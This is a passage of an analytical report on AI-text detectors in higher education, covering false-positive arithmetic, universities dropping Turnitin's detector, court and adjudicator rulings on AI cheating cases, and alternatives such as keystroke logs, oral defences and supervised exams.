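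A detector's errors may not be independent, because students keep much of their vocabulary and sentence structure from one essay to the next. If 1,000 honest students write 40 essays each, a 1% error rate produces about 400 false flags. If these fall at random, about 330 students get at least one. At the other extreme, all 400 fall on ten students, who have every essay flagged.

The detector's errors on the admissions essays were closer to random than clustered. If errors do cluster on the same students, those few suffer far more, and a tutor may take a second flag as confirmation when the detector has only repeated its mistake.

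### Washington State University's cancellation

In February 2026, Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector but kept the company's plagiarism checker. The vice provost explained the reasons to instructors in a memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026).

The detector had checked 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024. Davis took 1% of this number and concluded that the detector had probably flagged almost 1,485 human-written assessments. This calculation assumes that people wrote all the assessments. If chatbots wrote 20% of them, the estimate falls to about 1,190.

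The 1% rate is a bigger source of uncertainty, because WSU didn't measure it. Davis says Turnitin claims 1–2%. In 2023 the company claimed less than 1% for documents in which the detector found more than 20% AI writing, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Turnitin's later figure of 0.51% for academic writing would roughly halve WSU's estimate. Davis replies that other studies found higher rates, especially for neurodivergent students and those who speak English as a second language.

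The memo also doesn't give the total number of flags, so readers can't calculate what share were wrong. A detector that caught 80% of AI-written work would have made about 24,000 correct flags if 20% of submissions were AI-written, but only about 2,400 if 2% were.

Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the cases about inappropriate AI use before WSU's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the only evidence was a detector result. Some of those students may have used a chatbot, so this figure isn't the detector's error rate. WSU already barred instructors from relying on a detector alone. That rule protected these students from being found responsible, but they still faced an accusation and a hearing.

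Davis also objected that only instructors could see the detector's result, so a student couldn't raise a problem with it before the instructor did. Another objection was that uploading student work to outside detectors could break privacy law or infringe students' intellectual property rights.

### Other universities that dropped detectors

Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation when it disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023. It estimated that the detector could have mislabelled around 750 of the 75,000 papers its students submitted in 2022 (Token Runner, *Detectors Out*, 2026). The estimate treated all the papers as human-written, which was more reasonable here because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022.

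Baylor University let Turnitin's AI detection feature lapse in December 2023, citing doubts about its accuracy. Canada's University of Waterloo followed in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research that found detectors unreliable and biased against students whose first language isn't English. Some of that research dates from 2023, and the main commercial detectors have since done much better in tests. Most of those tests left out Turnitin, though, so they don't show that Waterloo was wrong about it.

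Colorado State University also had practical complaints, which it described in *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool*. Readers couldn't compare a flagged passage with a source, as they can in a plagiarism report. Instructors also couldn't turn the score off, so every essay would get one.

These universities didn't each run a separate test of detectors, and if they copied each other, the later withdrawals add less evidence against detectors than the first. Davis told WSU's instructors that the cancellation brought the university into line with others, including Berkeley, Indiana and Michigan State. Baylor University's *Turnitin AI Expiration* likewise notes that many comparable institutions had made the same decision.

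In South Africa, universities have reached different conclusions. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, reports the positions of nine of them:

| University | Position on AI detectors |
|---|---|
| Cape Town | Disabled its detector in October 2025 |
| Stellenbosch | Stopped using Turnitin's detector at the end of 2025 |
| Free State | Announced that it would stop from 1 July 2026 |
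| Witwatersrand | Has never used one, but would reconsider if accuracy improved enough |
| Nelson Mandela, Vaal, North-West | Use reports as supporting information only |
| Unisa | Requires academics and integrity committees to review reports |
| Johannesburg | Uses detectors selectively, with human review |

North-West University defended its choice by citing an accuracy of over 98% and a false positive rate below 1%. The false positive rate is more useful than the accuracy figure, because if only 2% of essays are AI-written, a program that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

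### British universities and Turnitin's licence

Several British universities decided in 2026 to leave Turnitin or cut back on it, mostly for reasons other than false flags. The reasons in the table come from *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) and, for University College London (UCL), from *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

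| University | Decision | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Southampton | Leave when the current contract ends | Licence terms on the use of data for AI |
| Newcastle | Leave after the 2026–27 academic year | Possible use of staff and student data for AI |
| Westminster | Leave in July 2027 | Confusing mix of submission systems; plagiarism checker of little use against AI; detector's false positives |
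| UCL | Phase out Feedback Studio, Turnitin's submission and marking tool, during 2026–27 | Proposed changes to the licence |

Only Westminster gives the detector's accuracy as one of its reasons. Luckhurst reports that cost is another concern, because universities are short of money and unsure the software is still worth its price.

Turnitin had planned to introduce new terms on 7 July for processing student work with AI tools, but universities objected. The company says it doesn't train a generative model, but it does train a classifier to recognise AI-written text. A university that objects to any AI training on its students' essays may not find this reassuring.

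### The case for using a flag as a prompt

WSU's instructors learned of the cancellation in the middle of a term, and some objected. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* sets out their argument. They said some colleagues used a flag only as a reason to look further, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. In their view, the memo cancelled the tool largely because of a use that WSU already prohibited. They added that online and writing-heavy courses can't easily move to in-person assessment.

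This argument is fairly strong. In the example with 20% AI-written essays, a department could investigate 1,680 flagged essays instead of all 10,000, and 1,600 of those flagged would be AI-written. Teachers can also still suspect students when the detector is off. In the study by Russell and colleagues, readers who seldom used chatbots for writing mistook about half of the human-written articles for AI writing. A student may be safer with a good detector than with a teacher who finds careful grammar suspicious.

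Davis replied to the Faculty Senate that most comparable universities had stopped using detectors, and that complaints from students who said they were wrongly accused were concerning. Neither point shows that a flag is useless as a reason to investigate. A better objection is that instructors in the hearing-board cases had already relied on a flag alone, despite the rule against it.

Using flags to prompt investigations also works less well when few students cheat. If 2% of essays were AI-written, tutors would investigate 98 honest students along with 160 who had used a chatbot. That may be acceptable if the investigation is a friendly conversation, but much less so if it involves withholding a mark for two months.

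Turnitin's own guide similarly warns against penalising a student because of the detector's result alone, according to Token Runner. Fresno State's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection Pilot*, a trial in 2025–26, presents the result as support for conversations about academic integrity. Only instructors could see the result, as at WSU.

### Adelphi University and a score of 100%

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay for a world civilisation course after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor gave the essay a zero and reported him for misconduct because Turnitin had scored it as 100% AI-generated. The professor wrote that Newby admitted using Grammarly but denied that AI had produced the essay. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of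 AI writing at 0%.

Adelphi's academic integrity officer notified Newby that he had broken the rules and would have to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to say that he had expected the office to make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless the student contested the claim again. The same officer rejected Newby's appeal.

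Courts in New York don't retry such cases. They ask whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. The judge, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding on 28 January and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Marber gave several grounds:

- The professor's email undermined the accusation.
- Adelphi hadn't given Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice.
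- The officer hadn't considered the results from the other two detectors.
- An appeal to the person who made the original decision wasn't a meaningful appeal.

Adelphi's own code required it to base a finding on a preponderance of the relevant information, meaning misconduct had to be more likely than not. Marber, the judge, didn't decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector was accurate. Marber faulted Adelphi for ignoring the output of two other detectors, so this is hardly a ruling against detection software. A 0% AI score is weak evidence that a student wrote an essay, but a university that relies on one program's score should at least explain why it rejects two others.

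### An expulsion upheld in Minnesota

Five days after the Adelphi decision, another American court upheld a much harsher penalty. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, had taken an exam in August 2024 that allowed class materials but banned AI. The exam lasted eight hours, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). Four faculty members graded his answers and suspected he had used a chatbot. One put the questions into an AI program and found its answers similar to Yang's.

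A hearing panel unanimously decided that Yang had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel relied on the markers' ability to recognise AI writing, on the irrelevant sources and missing citations in Yang's work, and on his repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. The record also included an AI-probability score, but the panel didn't rely on detector evidence.

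The Minnesota Court of Appeals found substantial evidence for the decision. It also rejected Yang's complaint that he had received a link to some AI-generated evidence only near the end of the hearing, because he had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months. A federal court had already dismissed a separate lawsuit in October 2025.

Yang had a full hearing with an advocate, witnesses and cross-examination, while Newby couldn't bring an adviser. That difference explains the two outcomes better than anything about the software. The Minnesota panel's evidence could still have been wrong, because people vary widely in how well they recognise AI writing and nobody had measured how often these four markers were wrong.

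### Fabricated references as evidence

References to nonexistent books are easier to check than writing style, and they were decisive in several cases. A master's student in Dubai argued that detectors were unreliable and couldn't prove misconduct, but the Court of Cassation, Dubai's highest court, rejected his appeal on 29 October 2026 (Ali, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*). An expert appointed by a lower court had found nonexistent or misrepresented judicial rulings in his thesis. The Court of Cassation held that doubts about detectors didn't invalidate this evidence.

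Bayes' rule shows why such evidence can help. When 2% of essays are AI-written, the odds that a random essay came from a chatbot are 1 to 49. The example detector is 80 times as likely to flag an AI-written essay as a human-written one, so a flag raises the odds to 80 to 49, a 62% probability. If fabricated references were 20 times as common in AI-written essays (an invented figure), finding one in a flagged essay would raise the odds to 1,600 to 49, or 97%.

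This works only if the two kinds of evidence are independent and the false reference has no innocent explanation. The Council of State, which hears final appeals in Dutch education cases, considered such explanations in three rulings in summer 2026. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* describes the rulings.

A student in Groningen asked ChatGPT to reorganise his reference list, and it introduced errors. He had an earlier version without the errors. His university still found that he had committed fraud, because three sources cited in the main text were missing from the list and it assumed they did not exist. The judge searched online and found all three. The court ruled for the student and said such carelessness should lower the grade instead of leading to a fraud finding.

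In Rotterdam, a student had ChatGPT compile whole bibliographies and didn't submit the complete statement of AI use that her course required. She lost her case because the court treated a bibliography as a full part of the work. A Maastricht student blamed the errors in her references on dyslexia, a bad internet connection and incomplete notes. She also lost, because the judge checked the notes and didn't find the errors in them.

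The Council of State says universities must prove AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", a much stricter standard than the Minnesota panel's. Yet in the Maastricht case the court had no conclusive evidence and decided that fraud was the best explanation. The best explanation can still leave reasonable doubt, so the Dutch standard may be less strict in practice than it sounds.

Germany's Administrative Court of Kassel upheld the University of Kassel's decision to bar two students from retaking exams after they used AI tools in their work, according to the OECD's *German Court Upholds Student Exclusion for Unauthorized AI Use in Exams* (2026).

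### Complaints to the adjudicator in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) after their university rejects their appeal. The OIA's *Casework Note* on AI says that the university must prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), and that the student doesn't have to disprove it.

This standard alone would do little to protect students from a detector's mistakes. A flag that is right 62% of the time makes misconduct more likely than not, even though 38 of every 100 flagged students would be innocent. The OIA therefore also tells universities to consider a range of evidence. It says they should understand the strengths and limits of detection software, show the student its report, ask about notes and drafts, and consider whether disability or a different first language could make the student's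 writing look suspicious.

The case summaries the OIA published in July 2025 show how universities fell short. *AI and academic misconduct* describes a student with autism who got a zero after a detector flagged an essay. The same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own. The panel read the detector's report and compared the essay with other work, but it didn't show the student some of that evidence or properly consider the student's planning notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

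A university questioned an international student about flagged coursework in an oral examination, or viva, without first showing the student the evidence. The student said too much time had passed to remember the work well, and that Grammarly had seemed to be allowed. The university gave the work a zero. The OIA upheld this complaint too. The viva had tested the student's knowledge but not how the student had written the assignment, so its result alone wasn't enough.

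In another case, the university said a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. The OIA found that the university hadn't shown what evidence supported its finding on AI. The OIA let a separate finding of collusion stand because someone else had given the student more help than the proofreading rules allowed.

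Fabricated references were not conclusive either. A postgraduate said the false references in a flagged essay were recording errors, and provided the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university found misconduct without explaining why this evidence was unconvincing, but agreed to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns. The only misconduct complaint the OIA rejected outright came from a student who had told examiners about undeclared AI use in a dissertation.

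These are selected cases, so they don't show how often universities get such decisions wrong. They mostly concern whether the university shared its evidence and gave reasons, and a student who wins on those grounds may still have used a chatbot. The number of AI complaints is also low. The OIA said AI was not an area of rapid growth in its 2025 casework, although universities report more cases in their own procedures. Students with light penalties may not bother to complain.

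Clear rules on tools like Grammarly would prevent some of these disputes. But in a 2025 survey reported in Token Runner, only 18% of teachers and 24% of principals in American public schools said their school had specific policies or guidelines on generative AI.

### Rules on machine grades

Students have less evidence when they suspect that software marked their work. An MBA student in England or Wales complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic, and cited a detector that classified part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university denied using AI and replied that detectors weren't reliable. The OIA agreed that the marker's account deserved more weight than the detector's result. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

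That is consistent with how the OIA treats flags on student essays. But the OIA can't overrule academic judgement, so it couldn't consider whether the feedback was good. A student who wanted to challenge machine marking would need to show that the university had broken its own procedures, which is hard without access to its marking records.

School students in Texas have a more direct remedy. They can get a person to re-mark an answer, though the $50 fee may put off poorer families.

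England's exams regulator, Ofqual, is stricter about who marks. In its 2024 policy on AI, it said that using AI as the only marker of a student's work did not comply with its rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions. The rules apply to regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, not to university degrees. An exam board that let an engine mark most essays alone, as Texas does, would break them. Using software to check human marking for errors fits the rules more easily, because a person still decides the mark.

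The European Union's AI Act allows machine marking, but it classifies AI systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes or decide admissions as high-risk. A scoring engine for school exams is in this category. A university that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to grade students may take on the legal duties of a provider, which include testing the system's accuracy and documenting how it works.

Schools that use a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it, with the power to override its output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them. It doesn't require a person to re-mark every essay, and the right to an explanation doesn't include a right to a new mark. The Act exempts some limited tasks, such as checking whether a teacher's finished marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern.

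The Act is less clear about AI-text detectors. Its high-risk list includes systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests. That could cover a detector an exam board runs on exam scripts, but it fits less well when a tutor checks coursework students wrote at home.

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. The date that applies to schools depends on whether that amendment is in force.

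## Checking authorship through drafts, interviews and supervised writing

A tutor who wants better evidence than a detector's score can look at how a student drafted an essay, question the student about it, or have the student write under supervision. In November 2026 the Office for Students (OfS), England's university regulator, urged universities to consider going back to in-person and closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026).

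### The Office for Students and Advance HE research

The OfS published this advice alongside research it had done with Advance HE, a charity that works to improve university teaching. The two organisations gathered views through roundtables, interviews and an online survey between June and September 2026 (Office for Students, *Artificial intelligence in higher education*, 2026). They heard from 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions, according to Goldbach's *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026).

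The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without showing the knowledge and skills the work is meant to test. Many students don't know what the rules allow, and universities usually can't establish for certain whether a student followed them. The report recommends secure assessment, in which students can't use AI, as the approach that is often most effective.

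The research is based mostly on people's experiences and opinions, so it can't show what share of coursework is vulnerable. The exam test at Reading is stronger evidence for the main finding, because Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI answers and got good marks for them. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*, found the conclusions "fairly obvious" and thought universities needed more help acting on them.

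### Keystroke logs and version histories

A keystroke log records each key a student presses and when. A version history is less detailed because it only contains copies of the document saved at intervals. If 900 new words appear in a copy saved three minutes after the previous one, the student almost certainly pasted them in.

Neither record can be rebuilt from a finished essay. Thibault and Sorokin (2024), in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, point out that software has to collect the keystroke data while the student is typing. (Thibault works for a company that makes such software.) A university that wants logs must therefore choose the software before students start writing.

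People tend to write in bursts that end in a pause or a revision. Researchers often use a pause of about two seconds to separate planning from typing out words, according to *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026). For example, Alice might type nine words, stop for six seconds, type five more, delete three of them and type another eight. Her log would record one burst that ended in a pause and another that ended in a revision. It would also record that she typed 22 words and kept 19. If Dana copied the same 19 words from her phone, she might type them in a single burst.

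In a 2018 report for ETS, Deane et al. compared retyping, drafting and editing. Writers who were drafting paused between words and sentences, and sometimes jumped back to change a recent phrase. Those editing paused for a long time before moving to another part of the text, and typed very little. A long pause can mean different things depending on the task. The table shows the typical differences for a new essay.

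| Signal | Composing | Retyping a finished text | Pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Often long, between words and sentences | Short | None inside the pasted block |
| Bursts | Irregular | Long, moving straight through the text | One large insertion |
| Deletions and rewording | Frequent | Few | Only after the paste |

Software can use these signals to tell composed essays from copied ones. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* cites a 2024 classifier that did so with 99% accuracy. That figure comes from comparing two clear-cut groups, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do when a student composed some paragraphs and copied others.

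ETS researchers have since published two more studies, one by Deane and colleagues and another by Jiang and colleagues. Hao, who co-wrote both, writes that process features effectively separated authentic writing from copied or AI-generated responses, but gives no sample sizes or error rates. Hao recommends using logs to support other evidence.

Keystrokes can also help show who typed an essay. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) describes a comparison of 3,110 pairs of essays, each pair by a single repeat test taker, with 3,110 pairs by different people. Some typing features were highly correlated across a person's two essays, so an exam board could use them to check whether somebody else had sat the test. This check wouldn't catch Dana, because she typed both essays herself.

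A student's typing habits might also change over a year or from one kind of task to another. Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues set out to measure this in *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, using 8,576 in-class writing sessions from two American middle schools over a full school year. Pauses depend on the task, so if two essays were written for different tasks, a tutor learns very little from finding that the student paused less in the second.

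### Retyped and offline drafts

Suppose Alice writes her essay by hand in a notebook and then types it up. Her log will look a lot like Dana's, with long bursts and few revisions. Both logs show that the text existed before the student typed it, but not who wrote it. Alice can produce her notebook, which is good evidence if it contains crossed-out sentences and abandoned ideas. She won't have that evidence if she drafted on scraps of paper and threw them away.

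Dana can also make her log look more natural by rewording the chatbot's sentences as she types, since she would have to pause to choose her words. Or she could ask the chatbot for a weak first draft and three better ones, and paste them in over a fortnight. A chatbot can write a series of drafts, although Goldbach argues that a drafting history is the one thing a paraphrasing tool can't fake. Goldbach's company, Mentafy, sells software that documents the writing process.

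There is also less evidence about real students like Dana than the 99% figure might suggest. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* used real keystrokes from people writing with an AI assistant, but simulated the cases where a person hands the whole task to the AI.

Logs are more useful for essays that mix human and AI writing, which text detectors classify poorly. If Dana pastes in a draft and spends two hours rewriting it, a complete log shows the paste and all her later changes. If Paul writes his essay in the logged document and then replaces it with the chatbot's polished version, his tutor can read both and check whether the chatbot changed his argument. But if he drafts in another program and pastes in only the polished text, his log looks like Dana's.

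### Privacy and disability

A log that can help identify a person by their typing is biometric data. It may also contain sentences the student decided not to submit and show what time they were working. Hao notes that testing software can collect such data unobtrusively, which is convenient for an exam board but means that students may not realise how much it records. For coursework, a university could reduce the intrusion by letting students keep their own logs and share them only if their authorship is questioned, though a student who loses the file may look guilty.

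Some disabled students will produce unusual logs. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, which may look like a paste. A student with limited hand movement may pause for several seconds between letters, and a rule that counts any two-second pause as planning would misclassify these pauses. Either student could explain this to a tutor, but would then have to disclose a disability to defend an honest essay. A university that relies on logs should test its software with students like these before it treats a strange log as suspicious.

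### Interviews and oral defences

In an interview or oral defence, a tutor can ask why the student chose one piece of evidence over another, what a cited article argues, or how the conclusion would change if a key fact were wrong. The answers show how well the student understands the essay, but they are weaker evidence of who wrote it.

A student who submitted a chatbot's draft could study it before her interview and answer well, especially since Contractor and Reyes found that students can learn from writing with AI. Someone who wrote her own essay could do badly if she is interviewed two months later, a problem one student raised with the adjudicator for England and Wales.

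Poor understanding isn't a reliable sign of chatbot use either. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a report on how students experience assessment, found students submitting work they couldn't fully explain, a problem Wonkhe says predates AI.

An interview can still help after a detector flags an essay. In the earlier example where 2% of essays were AI-written, the detector flagged 160 AI-written essays and 98 human-written ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that 60% of students who used a chatbot can't explain their essays, and that 10% of honest students can't either, because they are nervous or too much time has passed. Suppose also that these rates are the same among flagged students.

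| Interview result | AI-written essays | Human-written essays | Share AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't explain the essay | 96 | 10 | 91% |
| Can explain the essay | 64 | 88 | 42% |

A bad interview raises the probability that AI wrote the essay from 62% to 91%, while a good one lowers it only to 42%. Before using such figures in a real case, a university would have to interview students whose authorship it already knew and measure how often those who used AI, and those who didn't, interview badly.

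Interviews are also difficult to mark consistently. Students get different follow-up questions, and a second examiner can't mark the conversation later unless somebody recorded it. Asking more questions helps, but it takes time. If scores on any two questions correlate at 0.3, a standard formula gives the reliability of the total score over k questions:

reliability = 0.3k ÷ (1 + 0.3(k − 1))

Four questions give a reliability of 0.63, and eight give 0.77. At three minutes per question, an eight-question interview takes 24 minutes. A class of 200 would need 80 hours of interviews, or 160 hours of staff time with two examiners. This is practical for dissertations, but probably not for every first-year essay.

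Goldbach objects that oral exams favour students who think fast and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. The essay has no data on the size of this effect, but the concern is reasonable, especially for students who stammer or are speaking in a second language. If tutors interview only the students they suspect, anxiety could make the effect worse. A short conversation with everyone, or with a random sample, would feel less like an accusation.

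Interviews are most useful in courses that teach a subject rather than writing. If Paul can defend his argument in a history course, his tutor may not need to know who polished his sentences. If Dana can defend hers equally well, she has shown that she knows some history, but not that she can build an argument from sources. In an English composition course, neither interview would show whether the student can write.

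### Supervised writing

When students write in an exam room without a chatbot, an invigilator can check who they are and watch them work, so their marks reflect what they can do unaided. Alice should do about as well as she usually does on a timed essay, Paul's argument should still be sound even if his prose is rougher, and Dana has to write her own essay. Of the methods here, this one best distinguishes the three students' abilities, although it doesn't show who wrote the essays they already handed in.

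Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note for exam boards, says that supervision may reduce AI malpractice where it is effective. Unsupervised online exams lack that protection. Newton and Draper (2025), in *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations*, link such exams in British universities to high levels of cheating, which rose further during the COVID lockdowns.

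Even an exam hall isn't completely secure. An expert in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) described a case in New Zealand as a small part of a larger problem and warned that banning AI glasses wouldn't solve it. But cheating with AI glasses in an exam takes more planning and nerve than pasting in a chatbot's essay at home, so supervision should still put off many students.

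A bigger drawback of a two-hour exam essay is that students can't spend a week finding sources, discover that their first idea was wrong, or rewrite a chapter after criticism. If the assessment is meant to measure these skills, even a secure exam fails to do so. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) similarly called such exams a poor test of students' skills. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework.

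Supervised writing without AI can also remove help that some students rely on. Disabled students told Wonkhe's researchers that they used AI for cognitive support that their universities weren't providing. A university that moves to exams will have to provide that support another way, or students' marks will partly reflect the lack of it.

Hao suggests combining take-home essays with supervised writing and checking whether the two are consistent. Tutors should be careful about treating a drop in marks as evidence of cheating. Suppose the two sets of marks have the same average, a standard deviation of 8 each and a correlation of 0.5. The difference between a student's two marks then also has a standard deviation of 8, so in a class of 200 honest students, about 21 (11%) would do at least ten marks worse under supervision.

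The supervised mark is more useful as a mark than as a check on authorship. If the department requires everyone to pass the supervised part, Dana can't pass the course on her chatbot essay alone, and nobody has to prove how she wrote it. The department can still set a long essay for practice and research, but a good mark for it remains weak evidence that the student worked unaided.

A department could also supervise several drafting sessions for the same essay. The middle-school study shows that schools can collect keystrokes from ordinary lessons over a whole year. In supervised sessions, a tutor could watch students revise, and Dana would find it much harder to copy from her phone. Students would still do some of the research at home, so they could bring in ideas or notes from a chatbot.

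### Permitted and declared chatbot use

Universities can also let students use chatbots and design assessments accordingly. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes the "two lane model" used at the University of Bath. Staff must either hold an assessment in a closed, AI-free setting or design it on the assumption that students will use AI. This rules out assessments in which the university bans chatbots but can't tell whether students used them.

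Assessments in the open lane, where students may use AI, are hard to design. The Office for Students warns that assessments involving AI need careful thought if they are still to measure students' own knowledge and skills. For example, if a tutor lets everyone polish their work with AI, the tutor will learn little about the students from marks for cohesion, because polishing almost erased differences in cohesion in Inoshita and colleagues' test. It would make more sense to assess choices that students have to justify.

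In an example from York St John University, design students use Adobe Firefly, an image generator, to help create visual elements, then submit a process log that discusses their choice of tools, their reasoning and any AI-generated material. An essay course could similarly ask for the student's draft, the prompts, and an explanation of which suggestions they rejected. A chatbot could write that explanation, so the tutor would still have to ask the student about it or compare it with the saved drafts.

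A declaration helps only if it is honest. When Paul truthfully writes "I used a chatbot to polish my prose", his tutor knows to give him credit for the argument but not the sentences. But if Dana's identical declaration is false, her tutor can't tell that from the declaration alone.

Students have reasons not to declare AI use, even when it is permitted. *Ethical AI in higher education*, from the think tank HEPI, describes a low-trust culture in which vague rules lead students to hide legitimate help. McVitty reports that students are anxious about declaring their own use and suspect that their peers are gaining an unfair advantage. In HEPI's 2026 British student survey, 42% said fear of a cheating accusation would put them off using AI, according to the radio station LBC. Such fears make honest declarations less likely, but these findings don't show how many students lie on the form.

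A department could estimate this by surveying students anonymously after an assignment. If 30% of students declare chatbot use on the form but 50% report it in the survey, at least two in five users didn't declare it, assuming the survey answers are truthful. If some students also hid their use in the survey, the real share would be higher.
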